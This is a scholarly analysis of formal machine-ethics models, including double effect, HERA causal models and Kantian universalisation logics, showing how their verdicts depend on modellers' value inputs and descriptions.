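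A small version of Hal's case shows how much depends on this number. Hal's next delivery of insulin is two hours away, and if he waits, he has a 60% chance of dying in each hour. If he steals Carla's insulin, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies and a 10% chance that both die. Each death has a utility of −10, so stealing has an expected utility of −5. Waiting both hours has an expected utility of −8.4, because Hal has an 84% chance of dying. The other theory is an absolute rule against stealing. The table compares only these two plans. Kolker and colleagues give the results for the two rankings, and the other results are this report's own calculations.

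| Method | Stealing | Waiting | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism ranked first | −5 | −8.4 | Steal |
| Rule against stealing ranked first | Violated | Not violated | Wait |
| Equal ranks, non-acceptability (lower is better) | 1 | 0.84 | Wait |
| Equal credences, theft counts as −1 | −3 | −4.2 | Steal |
| Equal credences, theft counts as −10 | −7.5 | −4.2 | Wait |

If both theories have equal credence, the better plan changes when theft is valued at −3.4. Neither theory provides this number, because utilitarianism assigns no value to theft as such, and an absolute rule against theft does not specify how many deaths would be as bad as one theft.

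One convention rescales each theory's scores so that its best available option gets 1 and its worst gets 0. If the two theories have equal credence, stealing and waiting then tie at 0.5 each. Otherwise, the option favored by the theory with the higher credence wins. This method ignores how much is at stake under each theory, so a trivial difference between the options under one theory counts as much as a catastrophic difference under the other.

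Hypothetical retrospection needs no common scale, because it only uses each theory's own comparisons of outcomes and plans. But it also ignores how much is at stake. If we replace each death in Hal's case with a mild headache and keep the probabilities, the non-acceptability scores are still 1 and 0.84. Under this method, Hal should therefore wait in both versions, even though he will probably die in one of them. Many people would say that a person should not break into a neighbour's house to avoid a headache but may do so to save their own life.

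The scores also depend on how the program counts criticisms. Kolker and colleagues describe non-acceptability as the probability of a criticised outcome for each moral theory, which gives the figures in the table. But their formula counts every attacking argument separately. Waiting can turn out in three ways (Hal dies in the first hour, dies in the second or survives), and the rule against stealing generates an attack from each, so stealing scores 3 instead of 1, while waiting still scores 0.84. If the modeller split the outcome in which both people live into four slightly different ones, the score for waiting would rise to 3.36, and stealing would become the better plan. A finer description of the same situation can therefore change the verdict, as the choice of facts can.

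### The regress objection

Each of these methods settles one choice by introducing another. A modeller who can't decide how to rank two theories can give them equal ranks, but then needs a procedure such as hypothetical retrospection to break the tie. A modeller who prefers credences needs a common scale. One unsure whether to use ranks or credences could assign credences to the two methods, but would then need a rule for combining the results. A critic can conclude that no rule for combining moral considerations is better justified than any other, because each justification depends on a further choice.

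The conclusion is too strong, because some rules for combining several moral values into one fail conditions that are very hard to reject. Baum and Slavkovik give four minimal conditions for any such rule.

- Idempotence: if there is only one value, the result is that value.
- Neutrality: adding a morally neutral value does not change the result.
- Positive responsiveness: adding a positive value makes the result higher.
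- Pareto: if one value rises and the others stay the same, the result does not fall.

They do not apply these conditions to particular rules in detail. The next table does this for six simple rules, assuming that values can be any positive or negative number and that 0 is neutral. For the rule with priority classes, each value is a list of numbers, one per class.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Add up the values | Meets all four conditions |
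| Add up the values within each priority class, then compare the classes in order | Meets all four conditions |
| Add up the cubes of the values, then take the cube root | Meets all four conditions |
| Take the average | Fails neutrality and positive responsiveness |
| Take only the highest value | Fails neutrality and positive responsiveness |
| Take only the lowest value | Fails neutrality and positive responsiveness |

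The average fails because an option with a single benefit of 10 drops to 6 if it gains another benefit of 2. The last two rules resemble OneForEach and EachForOne, which compare the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked facts. Those criteria compare sets without giving them numbers, so this is only an analogy, but they fail in much the same way. For example, the lost phone should not have made it worse to rescue the child.

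Three rules remain, and they can disagree. Suppose one option causes three harms of −2 each, while another causes a single harm of −3. Simple addition gives totals of −6 and −3, so the single harm is better. The rule with cubes gives about −2.9 and −3, so the three smaller harms are better. If the larger harm belongs to a higher priority class, the smaller harms are better no matter how many there are. The minimal conditions do not determine how much more a severe harm should count than several milder ones, and the same difficulty arose with injuries and deaths.

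A critic can reply that the conditions are choices too. Baum and Slavkovik concede that some philosophers doubt whether moral decisions should aggregate values at all, most famously John Taurek, who asked in 1977 whether the numbers should count. Someone with this view may accept that the mixture of OneForEach and EachForOne rates one death and five as equal, but would reject positive responsiveness, which requires every extra benefit to improve the result.

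A weaker condition is much harder to reject. It requires that adding a benefit never makes an option lose and that adding a harm never makes it win. Someone who thinks that numbers don't count can accept this condition, yet it rules out EachForOne for comparing benefits and OneForEach for comparing harms. A similar condition, that an extra harm must not make a decision proportionate, rules out OneForEach in the proportionality test. With OneForEach, a program could approve an attack because it would also cause a trivial harm, such as scratched paint, and a careful modeller could hardly defend that. Modellers therefore have less discretion in choosing between the two published criteria than it first appears.

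A method for combining theories should at least satisfy unanimity, which means that if one of two options is better according to every theory, the program should choose it. Ranks, credences and hypothetical retrospection all meet this condition, so it does not help a modeller choose between them. The choice matters only when the theories disagree. They disagree in Hal's case, and the modeller has to choose between methods that give different answers about whether he may steal the insulin.

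## Classifying actions, causes and intentions

A program can apply the rule against stealing in Hal's case only after someone has decided which actions count as stealing. The rule therefore still needs value inputs, even though it contains no weights like those used to compare outcomes. Applying double effect also requires someone to distinguish means from side effects, and intended effects from merely foreseen ones.

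### The nature of a decision

The drone model's DecisionNature function classifies each decision as good, neutral or bad. In practice, the modeller enters this value rather than computing it from anything else in the model, and the deontological verdict follows directly from it. In their 2016 version, Bonnemains and colleagues declined to explain how the function works, saying only that judging the nature of a decision is complex and depends on the context.

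Both of the drone's decisions have the value "good". Someone could object that pursuing the goal is bad because it leaves civilians to be hit by a missile the drone could have stopped. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, changes only the value of pursuing the goal.

1. The deontological framework now rejects pursuing the goal and still accepts blocking the missile.
2. Double effect rejects pursuing the goal under both aggregation criteria, because a bad decision fails whether or not the harm is proportionate.
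3. Double effect still rejects blocking the missile, because the drone's destruction counts as a means. The drone therefore has no acceptable decision under double effect.

A defender of the published value could reply that deontology judges a decision regardless of its consequences, and that the decision here is to destroy a missile launcher, while "leaving civilians to be hit" describes a consequence. This reply is hard to apply consistently, because Bonnemains and colleagues give killing as their example of a bad decision, and an act is a killing only if someone dies. They class pushing the heavy man in the trolley problem as bad but moving the switch as neutral, although moving the switch also kills a worker. If a modeller classed moving the switch as bad because it is a killing, both deontology and double effect would reject it instead of accepting it.

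They may consider pushing worse because it uses the man as a means. But double effect already has a separate test for harmful means, so the model would then count the same objection twice.

Bonnemains and colleagues' example of reporting someone in 1945 shows another difficulty. DecisionNature takes only the decision as input, not the state of the world, so "report someone" has the same value in every year and under every government. To get different verdicts, the modeller has to enter two decisions, such as "report a thief to the police" and "report a neighbour to a regime that persecutes people", which puts the morally important information into their names. A function that also took the situation as input would make the verdict's dependence on the situation explicit, but someone would still have to specify which features matter.

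### Doing nothing

Omissions are particularly hard to classify. Bonnemains and colleagues ask whether it is bad for an agent to do nothing when it witnesses one person lying to another. They don't answer, but they class doing nothing as neutral in both trolley problems.

If doing nothing is always neutral, the deontological framework always accepts it, even when a care robot watches its user choke. If doing nothing is bad whenever the agent could have prevented a harm, a rescue robot that can reach only one of two victims acts badly whatever it does. More plausibly, an omission is bad when the agent had a duty to help, but then the modeller has to specify those duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* points out that a bystander at the switch has no special duty to help the five workers, and raises the question of what duties an autonomous vehicle has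 to its driver, other drivers and pedestrians.

The drone's decision to pursue its goal combines an act with an omission, since the drone destroys the launcher and fails to stop the missile. But DecisionNature returns only one value for both. A modeller who focuses on the act will probably choose good, and one who focuses on the omission may choose bad.

### Means and side effects

The published model contains the causal judgement that the drone's destruction keeps the civilians safe. But if the drone had strong armour and survived the collision, the missile would still not reach them, so the interception seems to save them and the destruction seems to be a side effect. If a modeller changes only this judgement, blocking the missile no longer involves a harmful means. Blocking it already passed the other two tests of double effect, so it is now permissible under the doctrine.

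The table shows the effects of changing the nature of pursuing the goal, the causal judgement, or both.

| Inputs | Block the missile, double effect | Pursue the goal, double effect | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both decisions good, destruction a means | Unacceptable | Depends on the criterion | Published |
| Pursuing the goal bad, destruction a means | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Own calculation |
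| Both decisions good, destruction a side effect | Acceptable | Depends on the criterion | Own calculation |
| Pursuing the goal bad, destruction a side effect | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Own calculation |

With both changes, all three frameworks accept blocking the missile and reject pursuing the goal.

Advocates of double effect have traditionally described self-sacrifice in a similar way. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a soldier who throws himself on a live grenade intends to shield the others and merely foresees his own death. Bonnemains and colleagues conclude that the doctrine forbids sacrificing oneself, but that conclusion depends on their causal judgement.

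The same reasoning applies to the heavy man on the bridge. A very tough man might stop the trolley and survive, so his death seems to be a side effect too. According to the 2016 explanation, the five workers live because someone pushes him, but this does not show that his death saves them. If his death is a side effect, pushing him fails double effect only because Bonnemains and colleagues class the push as bad. If they classed it as neutral, as they do moving the switch, double effect would accept it. A modeller who wants to allow the drone's sacrifice and forbid the push needs another way to distinguish them.

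### The closeness problem

What philosophers call the closeness problem is the question of how close a harm must be to what an agent intends before it counts as intended. *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) quotes an example by the philosopher Philippa Foot. A party of cave explorers lets a fat man lead the way out, and he gets stuck in the mouth of the cave. Flood water is rising behind him, and the others have a stick of dynamite. They might claim that they want only to blast him out of the opening, and that his death would be merely a foreseen consequence. Foot believed that supporters of double effect would rightly reject this excuse, but would find it hard to explain where intended harm ends and merely foreseen harm begins.

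Bennett raised a similar problem about bombing. A terror bomber kills civilians to demoralise the enemy, while a strategic bomber attacks a factory and foresees that civilians nearby will die. Double effect should condemn the terror bomber more strongly. But Bennett argued that the terror bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war ends. If they came back to life afterwards, the plan would still have worked. FitzPatrick (2006) writes in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"* that Bennett and others consider the way people apply the distinction arbitrary.

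One response is to count a harm as intended if it is close enough to what the agent strictly intends, but Fischer and colleagues find this closeness obscure. Certainty can't be the criterion, because the strategic bomber may be as certain as the terror bomber that civilians will die. Another response is to rely on the ordinary concept of intention. In *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, Delaney examines how far that concept supports a consistent use of double effect. A program would still need a definition of the concept, or a person to apply it.

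Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, tries to avoid the notion of closeness. In what Quinn calls direct agency, the agent harms people by deliberately involving them in something because their involvement serves the agent's purpose. The agent need not intend the harm. The terror bomber is a direct agent because the bomber uses the civilians to carry out the plan, whereas the strategic bomber has no use for them. Quinn does not forbid direct agency absolutely, but requires a greater benefit to justify it, because the agent treats the victims as available for the agent's purposes.

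This version could distinguish the drone from the heavy man. Pushing the man uses him even if the plan does not require his death, whereas blocking the missile uses only a machine, which presumably cannot be a victim. However, the modeller would have to specify who can be a victim and what rights they have. Fischer and colleagues note that Quinn limits direct agency to cases where the agent violates someone's rights. Otherwise, a commander who sends troops into battle in a justified war would count as a direct agent of harm.

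They also argue that Quinn does not escape the closeness problem. In their example, Jack wants to ask Mary for a date in the library, but would feel awkward if Sam were there. He sends Sam away with an invented story about music at a coffeehouse, and a drunk driver kills Sam on the way. Jack has deliberately involved Sam in something that serves Jack's purpose, has violated Sam's right not to be deceived, and has contributed to his death. On Quinn's account, Jack therefore counts as a direct agent of harm, though he did not aim at anything seriously bad.

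Quinn could require the harm to come from exactly the aspect of the plan that served the agent's purpose. Jack would then no longer count, because his purpose required Sam to be out of the library, but the drive led to Sam's death. But the terror bomber might not count either, because the civilians' seeming deaths served the bomber's purpose and their actual deaths were the harm. Quinn would need to say how closely the harm must be connected to what served the purpose. Requiring the agent to foresee the harm, which Quinn's definition does not do, would also exclude Jack, but it would not settle how to classify the terror bomber under the stricter definition.

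Quinn's justification attributes the wrongness of using people to certain objectionable reasons for acting. Reibetanz (1998), in *A problem for the doctrine of double effect*, objects that a person can also have those reasons for doing something that seems permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no clear solution to the closeness problem has emerged.

It also describes psychological research by Joshua Knobe, who found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. Suppose one person diverts a trolley towards a worker to save a rare wildflower, and another does so to save five people. People may say that the first person intended the worker's death and the second only foresaw it. The causal structure is the same in both cases, so the different descriptions seem to come from different moral judgements. A modeller who already believes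 that the drone should save the civilians may likewise be more willing to call its destruction a side effect. The modeller's moral judgement would then have influenced the classification that is meant to justify it.

### Double effect with explicit intentions

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, developed a version that represents intentions. It has five clauses:

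1. The action is not forbidden. It must be at least neutral in a ranking of actions.
2. The action's net utility is greater than a positive threshold γ.
3. The agent intends at least one good effect and no bad effect. The intended good effect must be enough to satisfy clause 2 without the other good effects.
4. No bad effect is a means to a good effect.
5. If there are bad effects, the agent would rather not be in a situation that requires the action.

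They formalise only the first four, because clause 5 requires difficult reasoning about what the agent would prefer in other circumstances. Clause 2 has the following form:

Σ_y [Σ_{f ∈ I} μ(f, y) − Σ_{f ∈ T} μ(f, y)] > γ

Here, I is the set of facts that the action makes true, T is the set it makes false, and μ(f, y) is the utility of fact f at time y. The outer sum runs from the moment after the action to a time horizon H.

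They tested the model on two scenarios in which a trolley is heading for two people. In one, the agent can divert it to a track where it will kill a third person. In the other, the agent can push the third person in front of it. Each death has a utility of −1, everything else has a utility of 0, and γ is 0.5. Diverting the trolley satisfies clauses 1 to 4, while pushing the person fails clause 4.

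The program takes the ranking of actions, the utilities, the threshold and the horizon as given. Whether an action meets the threshold can depend on the horizon. Suppose that all the deaths would happen at the same moment and that preventing a death counts as a benefit. Diverting the trolley then gains 1 at every later moment, because death is permanent. If the threshold were 5, the action would fail with a horizon of three such moments and pass with a horizon of ten. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that a longer horizon makes the doctrine stronger, but in this case it makes clause 2 easier to satisfy.

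Intentions are another input. In the simulations, the programmers state that the agent ought to save both people, and the program derives the agent's intention from this obligation. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that it would be better to derive the obligation from more basic premises. They argue that utilities are not enough to determine intentions. For example, two self-driving cars with the same utilities might each hit a dog to avoid a person. If one of them has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever possible, only the other complies with double effect. Nobody can verify compliance if a system reveals only its inputs and outputs, and asking it about its intentions would mean relying on its honesty.

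The formal version of clause 3 requires only that the program cannot prove that the agent intends a bad effect, so an agent could pass this part of the test just because nobody has recorded its intentions.

To check clause 4, the program removes every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the bad effect. If the good effect then fails to occur, the program counts the bad effect as a means. The agent can still save the two people without the person on the other track, so that person's death is a side effect. When the agent pushes someone into the trolley's path, the death is a means, because nothing would stop the trolley without that person. The test resembles Quinn's proposal because it depends on whether the plan needs the victim, not on whether it needs the victim's death.

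Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call this definition "far from perfect" and note that it becomes less intuitive when the two effects involve the same object. Three invented cases illustrate its limits:

- Without the drone, nothing stops the missile. The drone's destruction is therefore a means, and blocking the missile fails clause 4.
- A painkiller makes a patient drowsy and later relieves the pain. Without the patient, there is no relief, so the drowsiness counts as a means, although most people would call it a side effect.
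- A doctor kills an infected patient to prevent an epidemic. Without the patient, everyone else stays healthy, so the death does not count as a means.

The killing could still fail another clause. But when police officers shoot a gunman to save others, the test would also classify his death as a side effect, because there would be no threat without him. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola want their system to permit such a shooting (*AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, 2021). Clause 4 alone does not distinguish the gunman from the patient, so the program would have to rely on the ranking of actions or the recorded intentions.

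### Causal models in HERA

The HERA project (short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents") uses causal models to identify means. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) describes software that can apply several ethical principles to the same model. The modeller lists the available actions and their possible consequences, writes an equation for what causes each consequence, specifies what the agent intends by each action, and gives every action and consequence a utility.

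Double effect permits an action if it meets five conditions:

1. The action itself does not have negative utility.
2. The agent intends no negative consequence.
3. The agent intends some positive consequence.
4. No negative consequence causes a positive one.
5. The consequences that the action causes have a positive total utility.

The program tests for causes by intervention. If X and Y both occur, it sets X to false and recalculates the equations. If Y then does not occur, X is a "but-for" cause of Y.

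The result depends on how the modeller writes the equations. The 2017 paper does not include the man on the bridge, but a modeller could represent that case in at least two ways:

- Model A: the man dies if someone pushes him, and the five workers die if nobody pushes him.
- Model B: the man dies if someone pushes him, and the five workers die if he does not die.

Suppose pushing has a utility of 0, the agent intends only to save the five, and the other utilities reflect the number of deaths. In model A, setting the man's death to false leaves the five alive, so his death is not a means and double effect permits the push. In model B, setting his death to false causes the five to die, so it is a means and double effect forbids the push.

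Both models predict the same outcomes whether or not someone pushes the man. They differ only on what would happen if he fell onto the track and survived. Model A seems more accurate because his body stops the trolley whether or not he dies. It also has the same structure as HERA's model of the switch, in which one worker dies if the agent throws the switch and five die otherwise. A modeller who uses model A and wants to forbid the push could give pushing a negative utility, but that classifies the action morally, as in DecisionNature.

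The causal test works better for Bennett's terror bomber. The civilians appear dead because they are dead, and that appearance demoralises the enemy. If the modeller includes both links, setting the deaths to false prevents the demoralisation, so the actual deaths are a means.

In an example from the paper, a boat is about to sink with four people on board. If the crew throws the biggest person into the sea, the other three survive. Double effect permits this in HERA because the biggest person would also die if the boat sank, so throwing that person overboard is not a but-for cause of the death. In a similar version of Foot's cave, the stuck man's head is inside the cave, so he would drown with the others if they didn't use the dynamite. Many people would still say that the explorers or the crew kill someone, even though that person would have died anyway.

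Whether the program counts such deaths can also affect proportionality. HERA adds up only the utilities of consequences that the action causes. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) presents an example from Juno, a later version of HERA, and its total includes every consequence that occurs. Suppose a crew could throw five people overboard to save three, and all eight would otherwise drown. If each death counts as −1 and each rescue as 1, HERA's total is 3, because the action does not cause the five deaths. If every consequence is included, the total is −2 and the action fails the proportionality test.

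Equations also determine what counts as an omission. Lindner and colleagues represent refraining as a separate action, but they make the five workers' deaths depend on the agent not throwing the switch, so refraining causes no deaths in the model. Their table of results lists double effect as not applicable to refraining, although they write in the text that it permits refraining in the trolley case. If a modeller instead made the deaths depend directly on the action of refraining, refraining would cause five deaths and double effect would forbid it, even though the predicted outcomes would be the same.

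The choice between classifying an act and classifying its effects also comes up in an example about lying. A care robot falsely tells Mr Smith that it will end up in a junkyard if it can't motivate him to exercise. The lie gets him to exercise, which improves his health. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a modeller can give a utility of −1 either to lying itself or to the false belief it creates. Double effect forbids the lie in both versions, in the first because lying is a bad act and in the second because the false belief is a means to better health. If the modeller considered both neutral, double effect would permit the lie.

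Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that having to build these models by hand is a limitation. They also describe a robot that learns utilities from praise and criticism. In their example, the robot starts out considering deaths equally likely to be morally good or bad, and the same for cakes. After someone praises a cake and someone else condemns a death, the robot's confidence that double effect permits killing three people falls from 0.5 to 0.2. This calculation assumes that people are four times as likely to condemn something if it is bad as if it is not. Someone must still supply the robot's causal equations and intentions, and Lindner and colleagues leave uncertainty about these for future work. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, a 2018 paper that adds a Kantian principle to HERA, also requires the user to build a causal model before the program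 can apply the principle.

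## Attempts to derive verdicts without moral inputs

Every model so far required people to supply labels, rankings, weights or classifications. A different starting point might avoid this. If a program could derive all its verdicts from ordinary facts and a principle that every rational agent had to accept, nobody would need to decide whether a destroyed drone is bad or whether humans rank above goods. The principle would still be a value input, but it would not be discretionary, because no informed and careful modeller could reject it.

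### What the gap between "is" and "ought" rules out

The usual reason for doubting that moral verdicts can be derived without moral inputs comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics* (Pigden, 1989) opens with the relevant passage. Hume had noticed that writers on morality make ordinary statements about God or human affairs, then suddenly switch from "is" to "ought". He thought that "ought" expresses something new, so these writers should have explained where it came from.

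As a claim about logic, this means that no valid argument leads from premises without "ought" to a conclusion that contains it. In 1960 the New Zealand philosopher Arthur Prior produced counterexamples. Pigden, in *On the Triviality of Hume’s Law*, discusses three of them:

- Tea-drinking is common in England, so either it is common there or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
- No man is over 20 feet tall, so there is no man over 20 feet tall who ought to sit in an ordinary chair.
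- Undertakers are church officers, so if church officers ought to be reverent, undertakers ought to be too.

All three arguments are valid, but Pigden points out that they stay valid if we replace the moral words with almost anything else. For example, if tea-drinking is common in England, then either it is common there or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs. Pigden calls a word vacuous in a conclusion if any other expression of the same grammatical type could take its place without making the argument invalid. In standard logic, a word can appear non-vacuously in the conclusion of a valid argument only if it also appears in the premises. This holds for "ought" as long as "ought" counts as ordinary vocabulary, like "hedgehog", not a logical symbol, like "and".

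Gerhard Schurz does treat "ought" as a logical symbol, and his 1997 book *The Is-Ought Problem* contains a different proof. Pigden explains that if a conclusion about what ought to happen follows from premises without "ought", we can replace the required action with any other, including its opposite, and the conclusion will still follow. For example, a program can derive from "the launcher is armed" that either the launcher is armed or the drone ought to block the missile. It can also derive that either the launcher is armed or the drone ought not to block the missile, so neither conclusion helps the drone decide.

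Schurz's result does not cover logics that contain bridge principles, which connect facts with obligations. The best-known bridge principle is that "ought" implies "can". Another is that whatever is necessary ought to be the case. Schurz found that adding these two allows only trivial conclusions, because any facts from which a program could derive a duty would also guarantee that the duty is fulfilled. For example, if the missile necessarily falls, the program can conclude that it ought to fall, but only from a fact that already guarantees it will.

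Some philosophers still reject Hume's claim. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell’s "Barriers to Implication"*, considers one precise version of it false because "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory". That counterexample seems trivial in Schurz's sense. Maitzen, replying to Schurz and Pigden, claims to have valid, nontrivial and sound arguments from "is" to "ought" that use either-or premises. He finds the premise of an argument Schurz had offered, that Susan is either already married or ought to marry, highly implausible, since Susan might be a toddler or a nun. He considers his own premises much less contentious. But if a modeller doesn't already know which half of such a premise is true, accepting it involves a judgement about what someone ought to do.

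A program therefore needs at least one input that connects facts with obligations before it can derive what a drone should do. This input need not be subjective. Nobody can derive conclusions about hedgehogs from premises that don't mention them, yet facts about hedgehogs are as objective as any others. The connection could also be true by definition. Hume himself defined a virtue as a quality that gives a spectator "the pleasing sentiment of approbation", and then treated which qualities do so as a factual question. Or the connection could be discovered, as it was discovered that water is H₂O. Pigden concludes that the gap neither refutes moral realism nor supports the view that moral judgements merely express emotions or prescribe actions.

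### A logic of Kant's universal law

*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) uses a single connecting principle, the Formula of the Universal Law. Immanuel Kant held that people should act only on maxims that they could will to become universal laws. A maxim has the form "I will do this action for this purpose". In Olson's interpretation, acting on a maxim is permissible if and only if the action would still achieve its purpose in a world where everyone with that purpose acted the same way.

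Olson's main example is Karli, who wants money to travel. She considers borrowing it from Jan with a promise to repay that she does not intend to keep. In Olson's notation, her maxim M is:

For(Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli))

The program turns the maxim into a universal law, UL(M), by replacing the names with variables:

∀a₁ (Wills(a₁, HasTravelMoney(a₁)) → ∃a₂ Does(a₁, falsePromise(a₂)))

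Under this law, everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to someone. The program then assumes that Karli wills both this law and her own maxim, and looks for a contradiction. It uses four rules about rational agents:

- R2: Someone who wills a state of affairs does not also will its opposite.
- R3: Someone who wills a state of affairs wills everything that follows from it.
- R5: Someone who acts on a maxim performs the action and wills the purpose.
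- R6: If someone acts on a maxim, the action causes the purpose.

It also needs three background facts:

- B1: Somebody other than Karli wills to have travel money.
- B2: A promise to repay gets someone travel money only if the other person believes it.
- B3: People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones.

The proof has five steps.

1. Karli wills the universal law. By B1, someone else wants travel money, so under this law that person makes a false promise. By R3, Karli wills a world in which this happens.
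2. By B3, nobody in that world believes promises to repay.
3. By B2, no promise to repay gets anyone travel money there. Karli therefore wills that her own promise does not get her the money.
4. Karli also wills to act on her maxim. By R6 and R3, she wills that her promise does get her the money.
5. By R2, she can't will both, so the maxim is impermissible.

The only moral input is the principle that connects contradiction with impermissibility. The rules and background facts contain no moral words, so nobody had to enter that lying is bad, that promises bind or that Jan's money matters. This is a considerable advantage over the drone model, where a person entered "good" or "bad" for each decision.

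The method also evaluates actions together with their purposes. Olson compares two cases in which someone cuts another person. Karli kills Jan with a knife to get a job, while a surgeon cuts a willing patient to save the patient's life. A plain rule against causing harm would forbid the surgery unless someone added an exception. Olson's logic permits the surgery without an exception, because it would still save lives if every surgeon performed it.

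### What the proof still needs

Olson had to choose what "contradiction" means, which Kantian philosophers dispute. On the logical interpretation, a maxim fails if nobody could conceive of the action in the universalised world. False promises fail this test because promising would no longer exist, but murder passes because people could still kill each other. On the teleological interpretation, murder conflicts with a natural purpose that all rational agents share, such as happiness. Olson prefers the practical interpretation, on which a maxim fails if the action would no longer achieve its purpose. One reason is that it forbids murder without an extra kind of contradiction or any assumptions about natural purposes. This reason is sensible, but it partly relies on already knowing that murder should fail.

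The rules about willing also affect the moral verdict. Under R3, someone who diverts a trolley knowing that this will kill a worker wills the worker's death. An advocate of the doctrine of double effect would reply that the death is foreseen but not willed. A modeller who accepts R3 as a rule of logic has therefore taken a side in a moral dispute.

Verdicts also depend on the background facts. Suppose Karli wants to murder Jan because she wants Jan dead, and the only background fact is that murder kills its victim. The universal law is that everyone who wants a person dead murders that person. If nobody wants Karli dead, her plan still works and the program finds no contradiction, so the murder is permissible. If the modeller adds that someone wants Karli dead, the universal law requires that person to murder her. This contradicts another of Olson's rules, that willing anything requires being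 alive, so the murder becomes impermissible. Olson defends a similar assumption in the job example by noting that Karli can never be certain that nobody else wants the job. A modeller could defend this assumption in the same way, but whether Karli may kill Jan should not depend on whether someone wants Karli dead.

Missing knowledge makes the program more permissive. For instance, if a modeller forgets to enter B2, the program can't prove that false promises stop working, so it permits Karli to deceive Jan.

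### A purpose that few people share

Many people want to travel, but suppose Karli wants the money to visit a lighthouse that hardly anyone has heard of. If only a few people made false promises for this purpose, promising would presumably survive, and her promise would still work. A narrower purpose might therefore seem to make her maxim permissible.

In the published version, the verdict does not change. Under B3, people believe promises only if nobody makes a false one, so a single false promise destroys that belief. By R5, Karli's maxim implies that she makes one. The contradiction therefore follows even if nobody else shares her purpose. It also follows without B1 or the universal law, so universalising the maxim makes no difference.

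B3 is also too strong to be true. If the background facts include even one false promise to repay, made by anyone at any time, then nobody believes promises to repay, and no promise can get anyone travel money. Olson's logic would then forbid Karli to borrow from Jan even if she sincerely promised to repay. Neither this result nor the lighthouse case is in the paper, but Olson acknowledges the underlying problem. The practice of promising survives occasional false promises, but the logic can express only "all" and "some", so Olson plans to add quantifiers such as "few" and "most".

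That would make B3 more realistic, but it would also let narrow purposes pass. In an invented example, 1,000 people ask for loans. Of these, 700 want to visit somewhere, including 3 who want to visit the lighthouse. People stop believing promises to repay when more than half of the borrowers make false ones, and at present all the other borrowers are honest.

| Karli's purpose as written in the program | Borrowers with this purpose | Verdict with the published B3 | Verdict with a threshold of half |
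|---|---|---|---|
| HasTravelMoney(karli) | 700 | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| HasLighthouseMoney(karli) | 3 | Impermissible | Permissible |
| HasMoneyToVisit(karli, lighthouse) | 700 | Impermissible | Impermissible |

The last two rows describe the same plan. In the second row, the lighthouse is part of the predicate, which the program leaves unchanged. In the third row, the lighthouse is a separate name, so the program replaces it with a variable and the law covers everyone who wants money to visit any place. Whether Karli may deceive Jan can therefore depend on the vocabulary the modeller uses for purposes.

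### The problem of relevant descriptions

This is a version of an old objection to Kant. In *Modern Moral Philosophy*, Anscombe (1958) argued that a test of universal maxims is useless until we know which descriptions of an action are relevant. Any action has many true descriptions, and some pass the test while others fail. A modeller has a similar problem when choosing which facts describe a situation, but Anscombe's objection concerns how to describe the action itself.

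Olson notes that the murder of Jan could be described as "Karli destroys a collection of cells". The description is true, but the program might then permit the killing. Olson takes the maxim as given and calls this a sincere limitation. Olson cites the Kantian philosophers Onora O'Neill and Barbara Herman, who argued that finding the proper description probably still requires moral judgement. Both proposed solutions, which Olson intends to explore. For now, Olson claims only that the logic reduces how much moral intuition people have to enter, and accepts that some may still be needed.

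Many philosophers include a third element in maxims, the conditions under which the person will act. Olson leaves conditions out because people could tailor them to get the verdict they want. For example, Karli could add that she will make a false promise only on a rainy Tuesday to a person named Jan. Leaving conditions out prevents this, but she could tailor her purpose instead, as the lighthouse case shows.

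A Kantian could reply that the test applies to the maxim a person really acts on. If Karli would deceive Jan to pay for any trip, her real purpose is to travel, and the lighthouse is only an excuse. This reply deals with dishonest descriptions, but it doesn't help if Karli is normally honest and would lie only for the lighthouse. Someone would also have to find out what a person's real maxim is. For a machine, the designer usually writes the maxim.

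### Principles from the logic of action

*Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) does include conditions. It aims to separate two tasks that systems trained on people's behaviour tend to mix up. Ethical principles determine what has to be true for an action to be right, and observation determines whether it is true. A machine might get its principles from observation too if we added the premise that machines ought to share our values, but Kim and colleagues argue that this premise would need its own justification, which facts alone can't provide.

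They begin with the difference between an action and mere behaviour. A person who acts has reasons, and someone who takes certain reasons to justify an action must, to be consistent, accept that they justify it for anyone else to whom they apply. From this they obtain a generalisation principle. If C stands for an agent's reasons and A for the action, the agent's plan is acceptable only if the following holds:

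◇ₐ P(∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ₐ means "agent a can rationally believe that". The arrow ⇒ₓ means that agent x takes the reasons to justify the action. The agent must be able to rationally believe that everyone could adopt the plan while the agent's own reasons still applied.

In their example, someone steals a watch from an open display because they want it and can get away with it. If everyone with these reasons stole, shops would install security measures, and the plan would fail because the thief could no longer get away with it. Researchers could check this prediction by asking shop owners how they would respond to widespread theft. Similarly, an ambulance driver may not use the siren on every trip just to arrive sooner, because other drivers would start ignoring sirens.

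This method removes the need for separate rules about theft and sirens, and it gives observation a clear task. The method still depends on how people describe the reasons. Kim and colleagues require the most general conditions that the agent takes to justify the action, which excludes irrelevant details, such as the stolen item being a watch. But suppose a thief would steal only to replace a lost heirloom with an identical watch. So few people have this reason that shops would hardly react, and the theft passes the generalisation test.

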